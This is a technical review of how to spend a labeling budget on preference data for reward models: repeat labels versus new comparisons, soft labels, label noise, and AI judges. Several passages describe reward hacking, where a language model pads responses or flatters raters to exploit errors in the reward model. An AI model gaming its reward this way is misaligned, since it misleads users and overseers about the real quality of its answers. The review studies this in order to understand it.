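In *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal*, Yang, Cui and colleagues (2024) compared ways of choosing which response pairs to label, using a language model with 8 billion parameters that they had already trained once with DPO. The model wrote eight responses to each of 20,000 prompts, giving 28 possible pairs per prompt. Training on the pair with the smallest predicted score gap worked better than training on a random pair, and training on the pair with the largest gap worked worse. The model's own ranking matched the label on only 55% of the small-gap pairs and 63% of the large-gap pairs, so the small-gap labels corrected it more often. They also found it better to spend more of the budget in early rounds of training than in later ones.

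But a model may predict a 50% chance because it hasn't learned which response people prefer, in which case a label is very useful. It may also predict 50% because it has correctly learned that people are evenly divided, as they might be between the short and the detailed reply about necklaces. More labels will then keep splitting, the prediction will stay near 50%, and the selection method will keep selecting that comparison. Even under single labeling, the method can spend its budget on hundreds of new gift prompts if every prompt about gifts divides raters in the same way.

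Neither experiment tests this problem. In the simulations by Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos, all raters share the same underlying scores and differ only by chance. Yang and colleagues used a fixed reward model that always labels a pair the same way, so the pairs with small gaps are ones whose labels the language model has yet to learn. With human raters, some of those pairs would be matters of taste, and a single label would train the model toward the preference of whichever rater happened to answer.

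Some evidence comes from classification, where Chen, Lin and Zhou simulated 21 items on which the share of raters choosing A ranged from 0 to 100%. With an average of five labels per item, their optimistic rule gave fewer labels to the most evenly divided items than to somewhat clearer ones. With an average of 50, the item that divided raters exactly in half received the most labels, even though it had no majority.

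This happens because an item with 20 labels for each category still scores 0.061, almost the same as an item with two matching labels. The rule counts a right verdict equally whether the majority is 51% or 99%, so it keeps adding labels to closely split items. That may suit a developer who needs the majority view on every item, but it wastes labels if the goal is average benefit and people on both sides care about equally strongly, since either response would then do about as well.

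Goh and Mueller ran into the problem with CROWDLAB, an earlier method that scores items by how likely their consensus label is to be correct. It gives very low scores to items on which many raters disagree, and it performed poorly when they used it to choose the next label. ActiveLab's extra term, 1/K, lowers the scores of items with few labels so that they can be chosen over heavily disputed ones. This helps little when there are only two options, as in a comparison. If the raters are evenly split and equally reliable and the classifier is undecided, the score is 0.5, the lowest possible, no matter how many labels the item already has.

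A better measure separates the model's uncertainty from the raters' disagreement. Liu and colleagues list several scores for choosing comparisons, including predictive entropy, which measures how unpredictable the next label is, and posterior variance, which measures how uncertain the estimated score gap is. In the worked example, the next label is as unpredictable after 20 votes each way as after one each way. But the standard deviation of the estimated share θ falls from 0.22 to 0.08, so a method that uses variance would move on to another item, while one that uses entropy would not. For neural networks, the developer can train several models and look for comparisons where their predictions differ. If all the models predict 50%, they may have learned that people are split.

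## What changes when comparisons train a reward model

When comparisons train a reward model, average accuracy is no longer enough to measure how useful a label is. A classifier's errors each count once, on items much like its training data. But a reward model's scores are used to train a language model, which may then write responses unlike any the raters saw. Some errors in the scores influence this training, while others have almost no effect.

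### The information in a comparison

The calculation is simplest when the reward is a weighted sum of features, r = η·φ. The features φ are numbers that describe a prompt and response, and training finds the weights η. In a real reward model, the language model computes the features internally. Liu and colleagues list 4,096 features for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model and 8,192 for the 70-billion one.

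Because the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the gap between two scores, a label carries information only about features on which the two responses differ. Write Δφ for the difference in features and p for the probability that a rater picks the first response. If each of n comparisons gets k independent labels, the Fisher information, which measures how precisely the data can determine the weights, is

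$$I = \sum_{i=1}^{n} k\,p_i(1-p_i)\,\Delta\phi_i\,\Delta\phi_i^{\top}$$

The inverse of this matrix gives the approximate variance of the estimated weights. Suppose there are two features, accuracy and length, and every p is close to 50%, so that p(1 − p) is about 0.25. A developer could buy ten labels on one pair of responses that differ by one unit in accuracy and have the same length. The alternative is ten pairs with one label each, five that differ only in accuracy and five that differ only in length. The two designs give

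$$I_{\text{one pair}} = \begin{pmatrix} 2.5 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \qquad I_{\text{ten pairs}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1.25 & 0 \\ 0 & 1.25 \end{pmatrix}$$

With one pair, the accuracy weight has a variance of 0.4, but the labels provide no information about the length weight. With ten pairs, both weights have a variance of 0.8. If the single pair differed by one unit in both features, the developer could estimate only the sum of the two weights from ten labels, and could not tell whether raters were rewarding accuracy or length.

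New pairs help here because they differ in new ways. Ten pairs that differed only in accuracy would leave the length weight just as undetermined, and another label on an existing pair adds as much information as a label on a new pair with the same p and Δφ. But n comparisons can determine at most n weights. With 8,192 features, 10,000 comparisons with three labels each could in principle determine every weight, but 6,000 comparisons with five labels each could not. This is only a rough guide, because real features overlap and developers usually train the whole network.

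Reward models have to rely on features shared across responses because their comparisons are sparse. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) contrasts reward models with Chatbot Arena, a public ranking that used 1.7 million comparisons to score 130 models. Each model took part in more than 26,000 comparisons on average, enough to estimate its score directly. In typical reward-model data, each response appears in only one comparison.

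A developer can also get more from each label by choosing responses that differ more, but this reduces coverage. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) studied data in which the chosen response is the best of N and the rejected one comes from the rest. A larger N widens the gap between the two but leaves few comparisons among middling responses. On real prompts, 2,048 pairs with N = 16 produced a reward model as accurate as 8,192 pairs with N = 2. On synthetic data with 131,072 pairs, N = 2 was up to ten percentage points more accurate than N = 8. Pukdee and colleagues therefore recommend a large N when labels are scarce.

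The saving depends on how raters find the best response. Pukdee and colleagues say this takes log₂N comparisons, or four for N = 16, but that is the number of rounds in a knockout tournament, which requires 15 comparisons. At 15 labels per pair, the 2,048 pairs would need 30,720 labels, nearly four times as many as the 8,192 simple comparisons. A large N saves labels only if raters can quickly pick the best of many responses, as they might with images.

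### Majority votes widen the score gaps

If 60% of raters prefer response A to response B, the Bradley–Terry formula implies a score gap equal to the log-odds, ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41. Suppose the data contain many comparisons like this one, and the developer replaces the labels on each with a majority vote of five raters. A wins 68% of these votes, so the reward model learns a gap of ln(0.683/0.317) = 0.77. The gap grows as more raters vote on each comparison.

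| Raters per vote | Gap taught when 60% prefer A | Gap taught when 80% prefer A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.41 | 1.39 |
| 3 | 0.61 | 2.15 |
| 5 | 0.77 | 2.79 |
| 9 | 1.01 | 3.91 |

This is the overconfidence that Cheng and colleagues found in classifiers trained on votes. With a reward model, it also affects behaviour. When a developer maximizes reward with a penalty for moving away from the starting model, the best possible language model, as Liu and colleagues show, is

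$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\tau}$$

where π_ref is the starting model and τ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose A and B start out equally probable and τ is 1. If the reward model has learned the true gap, the trained model will choose A over B 60% of the time. After votes of five it will do so 68% of the time, and after votes of 25, 85% of the time. DPO has the same optimum, so votes distort it in the same way.

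Voting changes the size of the gap between two responses' scores but not which response is ahead. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only needs to put responses in the right order, which would make inflated gaps harmless. This holds for best-of-N sampling, where the developer generates N responses and keeps the one with the highest score. It is only partly true for reinforcement learning. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving τ, so a developer who notices the inflation can correct most of it with a stronger penalty, but not all of it, because votes of nine multiply the smaller gap in the table by 2.5 and the larger one by 2.8. A developer who doesn't notice will get a model that has moved further from its starting point than intended and has more opportunity to exploit errors in the scores.

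### Soft labels keep the gap

Soft labels avoid the inflation. If three raters choose A and two choose B, and the reward model gives A a probability of p, the total penalty for the five separate labels is

$$-3\ln p - 2\ln(1-p) = 5\,\big[-0.6\ln p - 0.4\ln(1-p)\big]$$

The bracket on the right is the penalty for a soft label of 0.6. Training on the soft label is therefore the same as training on all five labels separately, as long as the comparison gets five times the weight of one with a single label. Both penalties are smallest at p = 0.6, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.41. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) instead uses the squared difference between p and the soft label, which is also smallest at p = 0.6.

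Single labels don't inflate the gap either. If 1,000 similar comparisons get one label each and about 600 of those labels favour A, the best-fitting gap is again about 0.41. *Judging with Confidence* (2025), which trains language models to predict how preferences divide, notes that single labels recover the right probabilities on average, but several labels per item give a less noisy training target. The inflation therefore comes from voting, so a developer can avoid it with any number of raters per comparison.

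Studies of text classifiers suggest that soft labels improve a model's confidence estimates more than its accuracy. In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), a study of hateful and offensive posts, training on soft labels instead of majority votes did not significantly improve accuracy on any group of disputed posts. But it lowered the model's confidence in its errors on the boundary between hateful and merely offensive posts from 0.71 to 0.65.

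Developers can also repair much of the damage after training. *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (2026) rescaled the probabilities of a cyberbullying classifier trained on majority labels. Rescaling with the majority labels alone cut the squared error against the raters' split from 0.294 to 0.164. Training on the full split added only a little to what rescaling could achieve. The equivalent for a reward model would be to shrink all the scores until they match the soft labels on a small set of comparisons with several raters each.

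### Errors that training seeks out

Preference data cover only a small part of all possible prompts and responses, and they don't directly constrain the scores outside that part. Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026), in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, point out that optimization can systematically favour responses a model overrates, which amplifies its errors instead of averaging over them.

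A reward model can order most pairs correctly and still give the worst response the highest score. Suppose a language model writes 1,000 responses to a prompt, and the reward model ranks them perfectly except that it puts the worst one first. Only 999 of the 499,500 possible pairs are in the wrong order, so the reward model is 99.8% accurate, but picking the highest-scoring response returns the worst one. Suppose another reward model ranks the better 500 responses perfectly and places them above the rest, but orders the worse 500 at random. It is only about 87.5% accurate, but it always gives the best response the highest score.

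Random error in a reward model's scores does harm even when it affects every response equally. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) works out the case where a score is the true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed. If the two have the same variance, the reward model orders 75% of random pairs correctly, and on average half of a high-scoring response's apparent advantage is real and the other half is noise.

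Some reward model errors do little damage, and others even help. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) analysed a simplified model of how reinforcement learning shifts probability between responses. A wrong score usually does no harm if it is below the average score of the language model's initial responses, because training moves away from such responses anyway. It also has little effect if the language model almost never writes the response. Scoring a mediocre response too low can help when that response is much more common than an excellent one, because it prevents training from getting stuck on the mediocre one for a long time. The most harmful errors give high scores to bad responses that the language model is likely to write.

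### How well accuracy predicts the trained model

Wen and colleagues trained ten reward models on the same data with different shares of the labels flipped. They treated each as the true standard and measured how much quality a language model lost when it was optimized against one of the others. The rank correlation between reward-model accuracy and the language model's resulting quality was 0.75 for best-of-N sampling and 0.61 for PPO, where 1 would mean accuracy predicted the order perfectly. Reward models with similar accuracy could lead to quite different results. For PPO, the most predictive test pairs compared a top response with a middling one, which fits the argument that errors near the top matter most.

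Correlations are lower when the reward models differ in more than their share of flipped labels. Shang and colleagues trained four language models with 13 reward models chosen for their wide range of benchmark scores. The correlation between accuracy and improvement stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings. A version of accuracy that ignores probably harmless errors usually predicted improvement better, but its correlation also stayed below 0.4. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models can follow individual users' preferences, reports a rank correlation with PPO results of 0.37 for its own benchmark and 0.03 and 0.14 for two others.

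Six of the reward models in *RewardBench 2* (2025) were built from versions of the language model in training, and they scored between 59.9 and 68.7 on the benchmark. The language models trained with them using PPO all scored between 59.5 and 60.4 on other tasks. Reward models built from other language models, or trained on other kinds of prompts, did well on the benchmark and in best-of-N sampling but lagged behind in PPO.

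Wen's and Shang's teams both used reward models in place of human judgement and language models with at most eight billion parameters, so the exact correlations may not carry over to leading systems. Still, a gain in a reward model's average accuracy is weak evidence of a better language model. Repeated labels that raise accuracy by two points on ordinary comparisons may not improve the language model if the harmful errors occur on other comparisons.

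### Pooling across comparisons

Since optimization looks for overrated responses, the largest error matters more than the average one. Formenti and colleagues calculate limits on it in a toy example with one prompt and K responses, where every pair of responses gets n labels. One method estimates each pair's preference only from that pair's labels. The other assumes that each response has a single score and estimates it from every comparison in which the response appears. With probability at least 1 − δ, the largest error in any estimated preference is at most

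$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln\!\big(K(K-1)/\delta\big)}{2n}} \;\;\text{(separate)} \qquad \sqrt{\frac{2(K-1)\ln(2K/\delta)}{nK^2}} \;\;\text{(pooled)}$$

With 100 responses, ten labels per pair and 95% confidence, the upper limit on error is 0.78 without pooling and 0.13 with it. Pooling helps because each response's score draws on 990 labels, ten for each comparison with the 99 other responses. The pooled limit depends mainly on this total, so another label on the same pair reduces random error about as much as a label comparing the response with a new one. The analysis compares upper limits, not actual errors, and it assumes that one score per response can describe the preferences correctly.

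Most responses in real data appear only once, so pooling works through features that responses share, and these can spread errors as well as cancel them. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) shows a related effect in training with automatic checks. If a language model learned each prompt separately, optimization would not change the proportion of exploits among the responses that pass a check. Sharing what it learns across prompts can suppress or amplify exploits.

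Pooling also lets single labels average out noise in a theory by Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They find that the best achievable gain in true reward grows as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log n,\; D\}}$$

where D is a limit on how far the language model may move from its starting point. The upper limit on the gain depends on the number of distinct comparisons, with or without label noise, so repeats cannot raise it and can only help to approach it. To show that the limit is nearly achievable, Aouad and colleagues compare every pair in a small set of responses once. With 30,000 labels, that would be 244 responses with 243 comparisons each, enough for random errors to average out.

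The formula was tested on up to 300,000 comparisons labeled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the gain with clean labels, and 95% to 96% when random noise had changed a third of the labels. The tests did not include repeated labels or human raters.

The formula also implies that the returns to coverage diminish quickly. If the gain is proportional to √(ln n), going from 10,000 comparisons to 30,000 raises the gain by only 6%.

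### Bias that raters share

More labels reduce random error, whether they come from new comparisons or from more raters per comparison, but they don't reduce a bias that most raters share. One such bias is a preference for longer responses. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) attributes it to longer responses containing more information, which makes them more likely to include what the rater wanted.

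Suppose length has no real value, but each extra 100 words adds 0.3 to the log-odds that a rater picks a response. With 1,000 labels on pairs that differ by 100 words and are otherwise equally good, the reward model learns a length weight of 0.3 with a standard error of about 0.06. With 30,000 labels, the standard error falls to about 0.01, but the weight is still 0.3. Training on the majority vote of five raters per pair would raise the weight to 0.56. Even with a weight of 0.3, the language model can gain 0.9 points by adding 300 words of padding, as much as it would gain from a real improvement that 71% of raters prefer.

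Flattery works the same way if raters tend to prefer responses that agree with them. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) gives a general version of the result. In its simulations, more comparisons reduced the statistical error in the learned reward but could not remove the effect of a fixed error in the features.

More varied comparisons can still make a bias easier to correct. If the longer response is also the more accurate one in every pair, the developer cannot separate the weights on length and accuracy, as in the two-feature example. Pairs in which length and accuracy vary independently let the developer estimate the length weight and subtract its contribution from the scores. The developer still has to decide how much of that weight is bias, since some users want more detail.

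### Coverage against cleaner labels

When comparisons are cheap and errors are random, new comparisons are usually a better use of the budget than repeat ratings. They average out errors about as well, and they also provide information about features that repeat ratings leave undetermined. New comparisons are most useful when they cover the kinds of responses that training is moving toward. Formenti and colleagues trained language models to write pairs of responses on which several reward models disagreed. A language model used as the standard disagreed with the reward models' average verdict on 29.7% of the high-disagreement pairs, compared with 19.4% of all the pairs it judged. This method cannot find errors that all the reward models share, and *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) warns that reward models built to be different often share errors.

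The case for cleaner labels is strongest when errors are concentrated in certain kinds of response. *CleanRM* (2026), which studies ratings of single responses, shows that when the error rate on one kind is high enough, the wrong labels dominate training and the reward model memorizes them. It uses a small set of clean labels to calibrate the large noisy set. If most raters make the same mistake, collecting more votes from them would not produce those clean labels.

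A developer can also get more information from a single rater by asking how strong the preference is. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) multiplies the penalty for each comparison by the strength the rater reported. If the reward model scores the rejected response one point above the preferred one, the penalty is 1.31 for a slight preference and 3.94 for a strong one. Labeling errors are more common among slight preferences, so this weighting reduces the influence of those errors without a second rater.

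Because coverage has diminishing returns, a developer can use some labels for careful checks and lose little. Under the square-root-of-log formula, using 3,000 of 30,000 labels for checks, which leaves 27,000 comparisons, reduces the gain by only about 0.5%. The checks are best used on the responses that score highest after a first round of training, with raters who can look up facts or who are unlikely to share the first group's habits.

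## Experiments with preference data

Builders of preference datasets have divided their budgets in very different ways. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) treats how many raters to use and whether to preserve or average out their disagreement as basic design decisions, and observes that current projects make such decisions "in strikingly different ways".

### How datasets divided their budgets

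The table covers five datasets. Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data come from conversations between crowd workers and a language model. NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 is a set of rated responses. The newest dataset comes from *PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri and colleagues, 2026) and concerns AI agents that may leak private details when they write messages for a user.

| Dataset | Comparisons | Human raters per comparison |
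|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (2022) | Rankings of four to nine responses to about 33,000 prompts | Mostly one |
| Helpful-and-harmless data (2022) | About 170,000 | One |
| HelpSteer2 (2024) | About 10,000 | Three to five |
| MultiPref (2024) | More than 10,000 | Four |
| PrivacyAlign (2026), training part | 1,150 | Two to six, 2.5 on average |
| PrivacyAlign (2026), test part | 200 | Three to five, 3.4 on average |

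To save money, Ouyang and colleagues collected only one contractor's label for most InstructGPT comparisons, and they acknowledged that repeated labels could have shown where contractors disagreed. Later datasets are often smaller, with more labels per item. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) describes this as a return to small, carefully annotated datasets.

The Allen Institute for AI built MultiPref with crowd workers from the platform Prolific. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), two of the four raters on each comparison had a graduate degree in the relevant field and two were ordinary crowd workers. The 227 raters gave about 180 labels each and declared a tie in 26% of them. *ResponseRank* ignores ties in training, so about a quarter of the labels don't contribute to its reward model. Other developers who need a winner and a loser for each comparison might also discard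 ties.

PrivacyAlign uses labels from 599 raters, who gave about six each. Tamber and colleagues argue that human judgement partly defines what counts as a privacy violation, so an automatic check cannot replace it. They collected at least two labels on each training comparison and three on each test comparison, and added more when there was no clear majority.

Six labels per rater were too few to estimate anyone's reliability from the labels alone, so the team instead required a written reason for every judgement. A language model flagged vague reasons. The team then reviewed the raters with many flags and removed all the labels of those whose work it confirmed was poor.

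In PrivacyAlign, two raters judging the same pair of responses picked the same one 78% of the time. Shen and colleagues cite 73% for InstructGPT and 76% for an earlier dataset of summaries. These rates are hard to compare because they depend on which pairs each dataset includes. PrivacyAlign included a pair only if three language models all found a leak in at least one response and most of them agreed on which response was better. This filter probably removed many close calls.

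Raw agreement can also be high by chance. PrivacyAlign's raters marked whether each response omitted something important, and two raters agreed 76% of the time. But they marked an omission in only 16.5% of cases, so two people marking at random at that rate would agree 72% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, is 0.12 for omissions and 0.61 for the choice between responses.

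### Quantity, errors and pairing

The largest experiment on how to collect comparisons is by Sun and colleagues, who trained reward models in more than 12,000 runs. They varied the number of labels from 5,000 to 40,000, the error rate from 5% to 38%, and the way they paired responses. They treated an existing reward model's scores as the true scores and used them to simulate a rater's labels. The simulated rater made more mistakes when two responses had similar scores, as a person might. Sun and colleagues then used each new reward model to pick the best of 500 responses and measured how much the true score improved.

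One experiment compared the Bradley–Terry model with a classifier that takes one response at a time and predicts whether it won its comparison. The Bradley–Terry model did better when fewer than 10% of labels were wrong, but its performance fell faster than the classifier's as errors increased. A developer with one noisy label per comparison could therefore change the training method before paying for repeat labels.

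The choice of pairs mattered greatly. In one version, the researchers ranked ten responses to each prompt and paired the two in the middle. Reward models trained on these pairs often failed to improve the choice of responses at all. Pairing the best with the worst worked much better, but a developer needs an existing reward model to do this. Randomly chosen pairs had score gaps about as small as those of the middle pairs.

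Wider gaps in quality help partly because raters make fewer mistakes on those pairs. In an example by Sun and colleagues, response quality is normally distributed and a simulated rater is right on 67.5% of random pairs. Doubling the spread in quality raises this to 77.8%. A majority vote of three such raters on the original pairs would be right at most 75% of the time and would need three times as many labels.

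This seems to conflict with the finding by Yang and colleagues that pairs with a small predicted gap were the most useful. The results probably differ because of the labels. Yang and colleagues used a reward model whose labels were always consistent, so their close pairs had no random errors, whereas close pairs had the most random errors in Sun and colleagues' simulation. Close pairs are therefore a better use of the budget when raters can judge them reliably.

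Sun and colleagues also widened the gaps between compared responses by pairing responses to different prompts, which produced better reward models than pairing responses to the same prompt. The advantage was largest when responses to the same prompt were similar. Comparisons across prompts were easy to simulate because the simulated rater scored every response on one scale. A person may find it much harder to decide whether an explanation of the sky's colour is better than advice about a necklace.

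None of these runs gave a comparison more than one label. They varied the amount of data and the error rate, which resembles choosing between new comparisons and repeat labels, but the cleaner labels came from a more accurate simulated rater at no extra cost. The runs also went only as far as choosing among ready-made responses, because training a language model for each of the 12,000 settings would have required too much computing.

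### What flipped labels do to a reward model

Shen and colleagues swapped the chosen and rejected responses in a random share of the comparisons in four public preference datasets. They report that reward models were largely unaffected until 30 to 40% of the labels were flipped. With 30% flipped, 14 of 16 combinations of model and dataset kept at least 88% of their best accuracy on held-out comparisons. The worst combination, a 7-billion-parameter model on Anthropic's data, kept 79%.

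These percentages understate the damage because guessing already gives 50% accuracy. A reward model that falls from 70% to 63% keeps 90% of its accuracy but loses about a third of its advantage over guessing.

Random flips also shrink the gaps between scores, which majority votes inflate. If 80% of raters prefer response A and the developer flips 30% of the labels, A wins 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 62% of the time. The Bradley–Terry gap falls from 1.39 to 0.49, but A stays ahead. When Shen and colleagues flipped more labels, their reward models' predicted probabilities moved toward 50%. In reinforcement learning with a fixed penalty, smaller gaps mean that the language model stays closer to its starting point.

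If random errors do limited damage, removing them by voting brings a limited gain, which can be roughly estimated. Suppose two raters agree 73% of the time, as for InstructGPT, and all their disagreements are independent errors. Each rater is then right 84% of the time and a vote of three is right 93% of the time, so voting removes nine percentage points of error. Most of the reward models lost 5 to 11% of their accuracy when thirty points of error were added. Nine points would reduce accuracy by about a third as much, or one to two percentage points for a reward model with 70% accuracy.

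The alternative is to collect three times as many comparisons. Shen and colleagues cite an estimate from the dataset of summaries that doubling the number of comparisons adds about 1.1% to accuracy. Tripling it would add about 1.7%, so the two options are nearly equal. On SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, each doubling added 2.4 to 4.7%, so new comparisons would be clearly better. This calculation combines results from different datasets and assumes that every disagreement is an error, so it shows only that neither option is overwhelmingly better in general.

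Adding more comparisons of the same kind did little to improve performance on other tasks. On RewardBench, a public test of reward models, enlarging a dataset often didn't improve scores and sometimes lowered them. Training on 10,000 comparisons from SafeRLHF gave better results than training on 140,000 from Anthropic's data. The choice of prompts and responses can therefore matter more than the size of the dataset or the number of raters.

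Shen and colleagues measured only the reward models. Wen and colleagues measured how flipped labels affected the trained language models, but they also changed the share of wrong labels directly instead of collecting several labels per comparison.

### Curating millions of existing pairs

For Skywork-Reward-V2, Liu and colleagues collected already labeled pairs and asked whether adding more of them improves a reward model. In a test on 16 million pairs, adding 12 million unchecked pairs did not raise benchmark scores above those of the first model, which was trained on a small seed dataset. When the team checked the labels first, scores rose as the data grew. An 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on 290,000 checked pairs, or 1.8% of the total, outscored the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters.

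The result is weaker evidence against single labeling than it may seem. The pairs came from many sources with different standards. More than 99% of them contained text from language models, and language models also supplied many of the labels. Errors in such data are likely to be systematic. Twelve million pairs, each judged once by a human rater under the same instructions, might have helped much more.

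Still, checking an existing label amounts to buying a second one, so the experiment provides evidence about which second labels are worth buying. Liu and colleagues compared several types of check in the first round of curation. Having language models check the new pairs raised the average benchmark score by only 0.1 points. Human checks gave the largest improvement and brought the reward model 2.3 points above its starting score.

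The human checks also differed in quality. In a separate test, the same raters worked on three similar subsets under different conditions. The test started from a reward model with a score of 71.0.

| What the raters had | Score afterwards | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and the two responses | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| Also a description of the task and what to look for | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| Also search engines, language models and a full protocol | 74.2 | 3.2 |

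The gain of 0.4 could be chance, because reward models trained on the three subsets before the test already differed by up to 0.6 points. The gain of 3.2 is much too large for that explanation. A developer who can pay to have comparisons checked a second time might therefore get more from giving one rater better tools than from adding another rater who sees only the two responses. The test does not settle this, because it did not include a majority vote or equalise the cost of the conditions, and a judgement could take anywhere from ten seconds to five minutes.

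To get a second opinion on more pairs than people could check, Liu and colleagues used models trained on human judgements. They trained one reward model only on pairs that people had verified. They kept about five million further pairs without relabelling them because the original label agreed with that reward model and with either the language-model judges or the best reward model so far. They also found that flipping the labels of many rejected pairs made them useful for training, which suggests that a good share of those labels had been wrong.

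This approach favours a single standard. Fewer than 20 people did the human work, following set guidelines and discarding pairs when they could not tell which response was better. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the protocol may not fully capture minority preferences. In early trials, mixing pairs with opposite preferences led reward models to rely on superficial features such as formatting. Contradictory labels can have this effect even when no rater has made a mistake.

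### The missing head-to-head test

The most direct experiment would hold the number of human labels fixed, vary the number of raters per comparison, and measure how the trained language model behaves. No published study appears to have done this. Chen and colleagues did the equivalent for text classification, where 12,000 items with one label each beat 4,000 items with three. However, their tasks had correct categories and did not involve a reward model.

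*Annotation-Efficient Language Model Alignment via Diverse and Representative Response Texts* (2024) describes a partly similar experiment. It held the number of labels fixed and measured the trained language model, but it varied how many responses to each prompt were labelled. Each label is a judgement of one response. Most of the designs with more than two responses per prompt used only the best and the worst for training. The table shows how often three automatic scorers rated the trained model's responses above the starting model's, so 50% means no improvement.

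| How the same number of labels was spent | OASST | Eurus | PairRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| All prompts, two random responses | 52.4–55.5 | 51.1–52.1 | 52.2–54.1 |
| Half the prompts, four responses | 53.2 | 51.7 | 53.8 |
| A quarter of the prompts, eight responses | 52.9 | 51.0 | 53.0 |
| 1/64 of the prompts, 128 responses | 50.9 | 49.7 | 49.4 |
| All prompts, two varied and representative responses | 55.4 | 54.0 | 53.9 |

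The ranges in the first row cover three ways of sampling responses. Halving the number of prompts made little difference, but concentrating the labels on 1/64 of the prompts removed nearly all the benefit of training. Carefully selecting two responses per prompt gave good results without extra labels. These results suggest that covering many prompts is better, though a second response to the same prompt adds new information that a second rater on the same response does not.

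*iREPO* (2024) varied the number of raters judging the same responses and measured the trained language model's performance, but the raters were AI models. Going from 5 raters to 21 had minimal effect, and 9 did slightly better than the other numbers. The total number of labels was not fixed, so the larger groups used up to about four times as many labels without a clear improvement. However, the smallest group had 5 raters, and most of the gain from voting usually comes before the fifth rater.

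MultiPref already contains the labels for a proper test with people. A developer could train one model on 10,000 comparisons with one label each and another on 2,500 comparisons with all four labels, then have new raters compare the two models' responses. *ResponseRank* used the first half of this design, drawing one of the four labels at random for each comparison to imitate how developers usually collect data.

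*ResponseRank* shrinks the dataset by adding all the comparisons of one rater, then all those of the next, until it reaches the intended size. Keeping a random tenth of the comparisons would leave many raters with only a few labels, which changes m as well as n. A fair test of k would need similar care, because otherwise a difference between the two models could come from how many labels each rater gave.

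### Sending comparisons to people or to a model

A language model can also act as a rater, called an AI judge, usually for a small fraction of what a person costs. This gives developers another option besides paying for a new comparison or a second human rater. They can give the judge the comparisons it handles well and save human labels for the rest.

Miranda (2024), in *Hybrid preferences*, describes a method for dividing the work. It uses MultiPref, in which every comparison has labels from both people and GPT-4, and works in four steps:

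1. Create many versions of the dataset, each with a different selection of comparisons carrying human labels and GPT-4's labels on the rest.
2. Train a reward model on each version and record its RewardBench score.
3. Fit a formula that predicts the score from the kinds of comparisons that went to people, such as how many had long prompts or very similar responses.
4. Use the formula to predict the scores of many new divisions without training on them, and choose the best.

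The formula is a quadratic regression, so the predicted benefit of having people label more comparisons of one kind can level off or turn negative. A reward model trained with human labels on about 37% of the comparisons scored higher than one trained entirely on MultiPref's human labels. Miranda reports similar patterns on HelpSteer2 and two other datasets.

Human labels helped most on prompts with moderate safety concerns or moderately complex requests. Miranda suggests that simple comparisons may not need a person and that very complex ones may be as hard for people as for the model. The benefit came from choosing where to use human labels, as it did with the second labels that Chen and colleagues bought.

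The method divides comparisons between people and GPT-4 according to the predicted RewardBench score, which does not directly measure what users prefer. Liu and colleagues point out that RewardBench's pairs were built partly by automatic means, and that reward models whose scores rose from about 80 to above 90 did not consistently improve on other benchmarks. GPT-4's labels may suit such a test better than they suit users. The experiment also does not test spending the money saved on more raters for the 37% of comparisons that people judge.

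### Using human labels to teach a judge

Developers can also train the judge on some human labels and have it label the rest. Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026) did this in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, using language models of 125 million and 500 million parameters, tiny by current standards. In the main setup, the small model learned from human labels on 30% of the comparisons and then labeled the other 70%. They then trained a larger language model on those labels with DPO.

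Each comparison counted in proportion to the small model's confidence. If the small model scores the two responses $s^+$ and $s^-$, with $s^+$ the higher, the weight is

$$C = 2\left(\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s^+-s^-)}} - \frac{1}{2}\right)$$

A gap of 3 gives a weight of 0.91, while a gap of 0.2 gives 0.10. On Anthropic's data, the larger model did better with these labels than a model trained by ordinary DPO on human labels, even when people had labeled only 20% of the comparisons (about 34,000).

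Like the classifiers used in place of a second rater, the small model pools many people's labels on similar comparisons, which may explain its success. But it also averages away minority preferences and gives almost no weight to comparisons that divide people evenly. The experiments used a reward model to measure how often each trained model improved on its starting point, and the reward model may also favor clear, popular choices. Afzali and colleagues ran each experiment once, so small differences between settings mean little.

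Tamber and colleagues used the human labels more directly. For each prompt, an AI judge compared new responses from the agent they were training. The judge's instructions included the two earlier responses to that prompt and everything the raters had written about them. For comparison, they also trained a reward model on the labels in the usual way, with the average of the raters' votes as its target. The table shows the percentage of responses that neither leaked private details nor omitted anything important.

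| Language model | Before training | Trained reward model | Judge with the raters' notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 18.9 | 25.8 | 27.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.3 | 18.4 | 28.1 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B | 19.1 | 26.1 | 32.6 |

Without the notes, the same judge predicted the raters' choices with near-chance accuracy, and training with it made the agents worse. The notes therefore supplied most of the useful information. Part of the final advantage may come from the evaluation, which also used AI judges that had read raters' notes. Tamber and colleagues did not vary the number of raters per prompt, but in their method a second rater contributes a written explanation as well as a vote.

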